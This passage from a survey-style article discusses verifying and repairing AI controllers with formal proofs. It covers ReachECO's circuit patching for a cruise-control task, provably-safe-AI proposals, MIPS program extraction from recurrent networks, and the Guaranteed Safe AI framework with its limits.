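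If the proof fails, ReachECO searches for an earlier action to change, because vetoing an action at the last moment may be too late for a car already going too fast to avoid a collision by braking. It then patches the circuit for the affected cells and leaves the circuit's behaviour in all other cells unchanged.

One test involved a car that must not hit the car in front. The table compares ReachECO with two methods that retrain the controller until a verification program accepts it. All three knew in advance which situations make a collision unavoidable, and the figures are averages over five controllers:

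| Method | Type of controller | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | logic circuit | 2 seconds | 8% |
| Retraining | logic circuit | 25 seconds | 97% |
| Retraining | ReLU network | 29 minutes | 48% |

The two retraining rows give the fairer comparison between circuits and ordinary networks, and there the circuits were about 70 times as fast. The verification programs also differed, so the type of controller may not explain the whole difference.

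A second driving task shows why a proof can add to random tests. The original controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the violation was a rare one that the simulations missed or one that appeared only because the computed regions are larger than the true ones.

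The proofs also depend on the equations used to model the surroundings. In the first task, these equations have the car in front driving at a constant speed, so the guarantee doesn't cover sudden braking. The tasks involve relatively few variables, and Kresse and colleagues regard scaling to larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

### Safety proposals that rely on checkable programs

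Some researchers hope to make much more powerful AI safe by similar means. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose the following path:

1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. Other AI tools extract what it has learned as ordinary code, or a language model writes the code directly.
3. The code comes with a formal proof that it meets a human specification.
4. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code without one.

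Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long.

They expect that powerful programs in use "will generally not be neural networks". The proof concerns the extracted program, which is the one that runs, so their plan doesn't require faithful extraction. If the program differs from the network, it may be less useful or the proof may fail, but nobody relies on a false claim about the network. The program could still lose something valuable that the specification doesn't mention.

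Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a network with code shouldn't reduce performance, because networks are special in how they learn rather than in how they run. But this assumes that the code reproduces what the network does, and discretization has often failed to do this even for models designed as logic. They also hope to use the same tools to diagnose whether a network is trustworthy. If the network stays in use, that diagnosis requires a faithful description of it.

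Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the extraction step with a system called MIPS. Tegmark was one of the researchers. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a memory in the form of a few numbers. MIPS then works as follows:

1. It simplifies the network and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
2. It groups the memory states into clusters and tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
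3. It records in a table how each input changes these labels.
4. It searches for a short formula that matches the table and writes it as Python code.

The benchmark had 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or finding the largest number so far, after Michaud and colleagues removed every task on which the networks failed to reach 100% accuracy. MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62, so extraction failed for almost half of the networks even though all had learned their tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 tasks from examples alone but missed 13 that MIPS solved.

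Some failures occurred because memory states that were too noisy put a few wrong numbers in the table. Others occurred because the network stored information in continuous values. For example, MIPS failed on every task that required finding the most frequent number in a list.

Michaud and colleagues formally verified one of the 32 programs, which adds two 10-bit numbers. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it gives the right sum for all inputs. The proof compares the program with the definition of addition and doesn't involve the network. The evidence about the network is a perfect score on at least one batch of 65,536 test cases, out of about a million possible inputs. The proof is enough for someone who wants a correct adding program, but it doesn't show that the network adds correctly on every input.

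*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which also lists Tegmark and Omohundro among its authors, makes extraction optional. It calls for three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

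Dalrymple and colleagues say that this can work even if nobody can interpret the AI. The verifier could examine the network itself or check each of its outputs before anyone acts on it. Faithful extraction is necessary only if the verifier examines an extracted program while the network keeps making the decisions.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates both proposals, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI was feasible. He expected that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power, and that a revision of our understanding of physics could make the proof irrelevant. The paper also argues that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

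Dalrymple and colleagues answer the last point by including uncertainty in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that the AI is safe for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As with disagreements between rules and models, this bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With an ε of 0.1%, it is only about 37% after 1,000 steps.

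They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form people cannot check.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue more generally for insisting on proofs. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful AI might find that way. But a proof can exist and still be too long to find in practice. For example, a leading solver could not prove in a day that the sorting circuits were equivalent, although they were.

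ReachECO, from 2026, has all three components that Dalrymple and colleagues call for, and Alessandro Abate is an author of both papers. The equations of motion are the world model, the list of unsafe situations is the specification, and the calculation of reachable regions is the verifier. ReachECO needs no faithful extraction because the trained controller is already a circuit. The cruise-control task also has an unusually simple specification, requiring only that the distance to the car in front stay above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because "harm" is vague and depends on many facts about the world.
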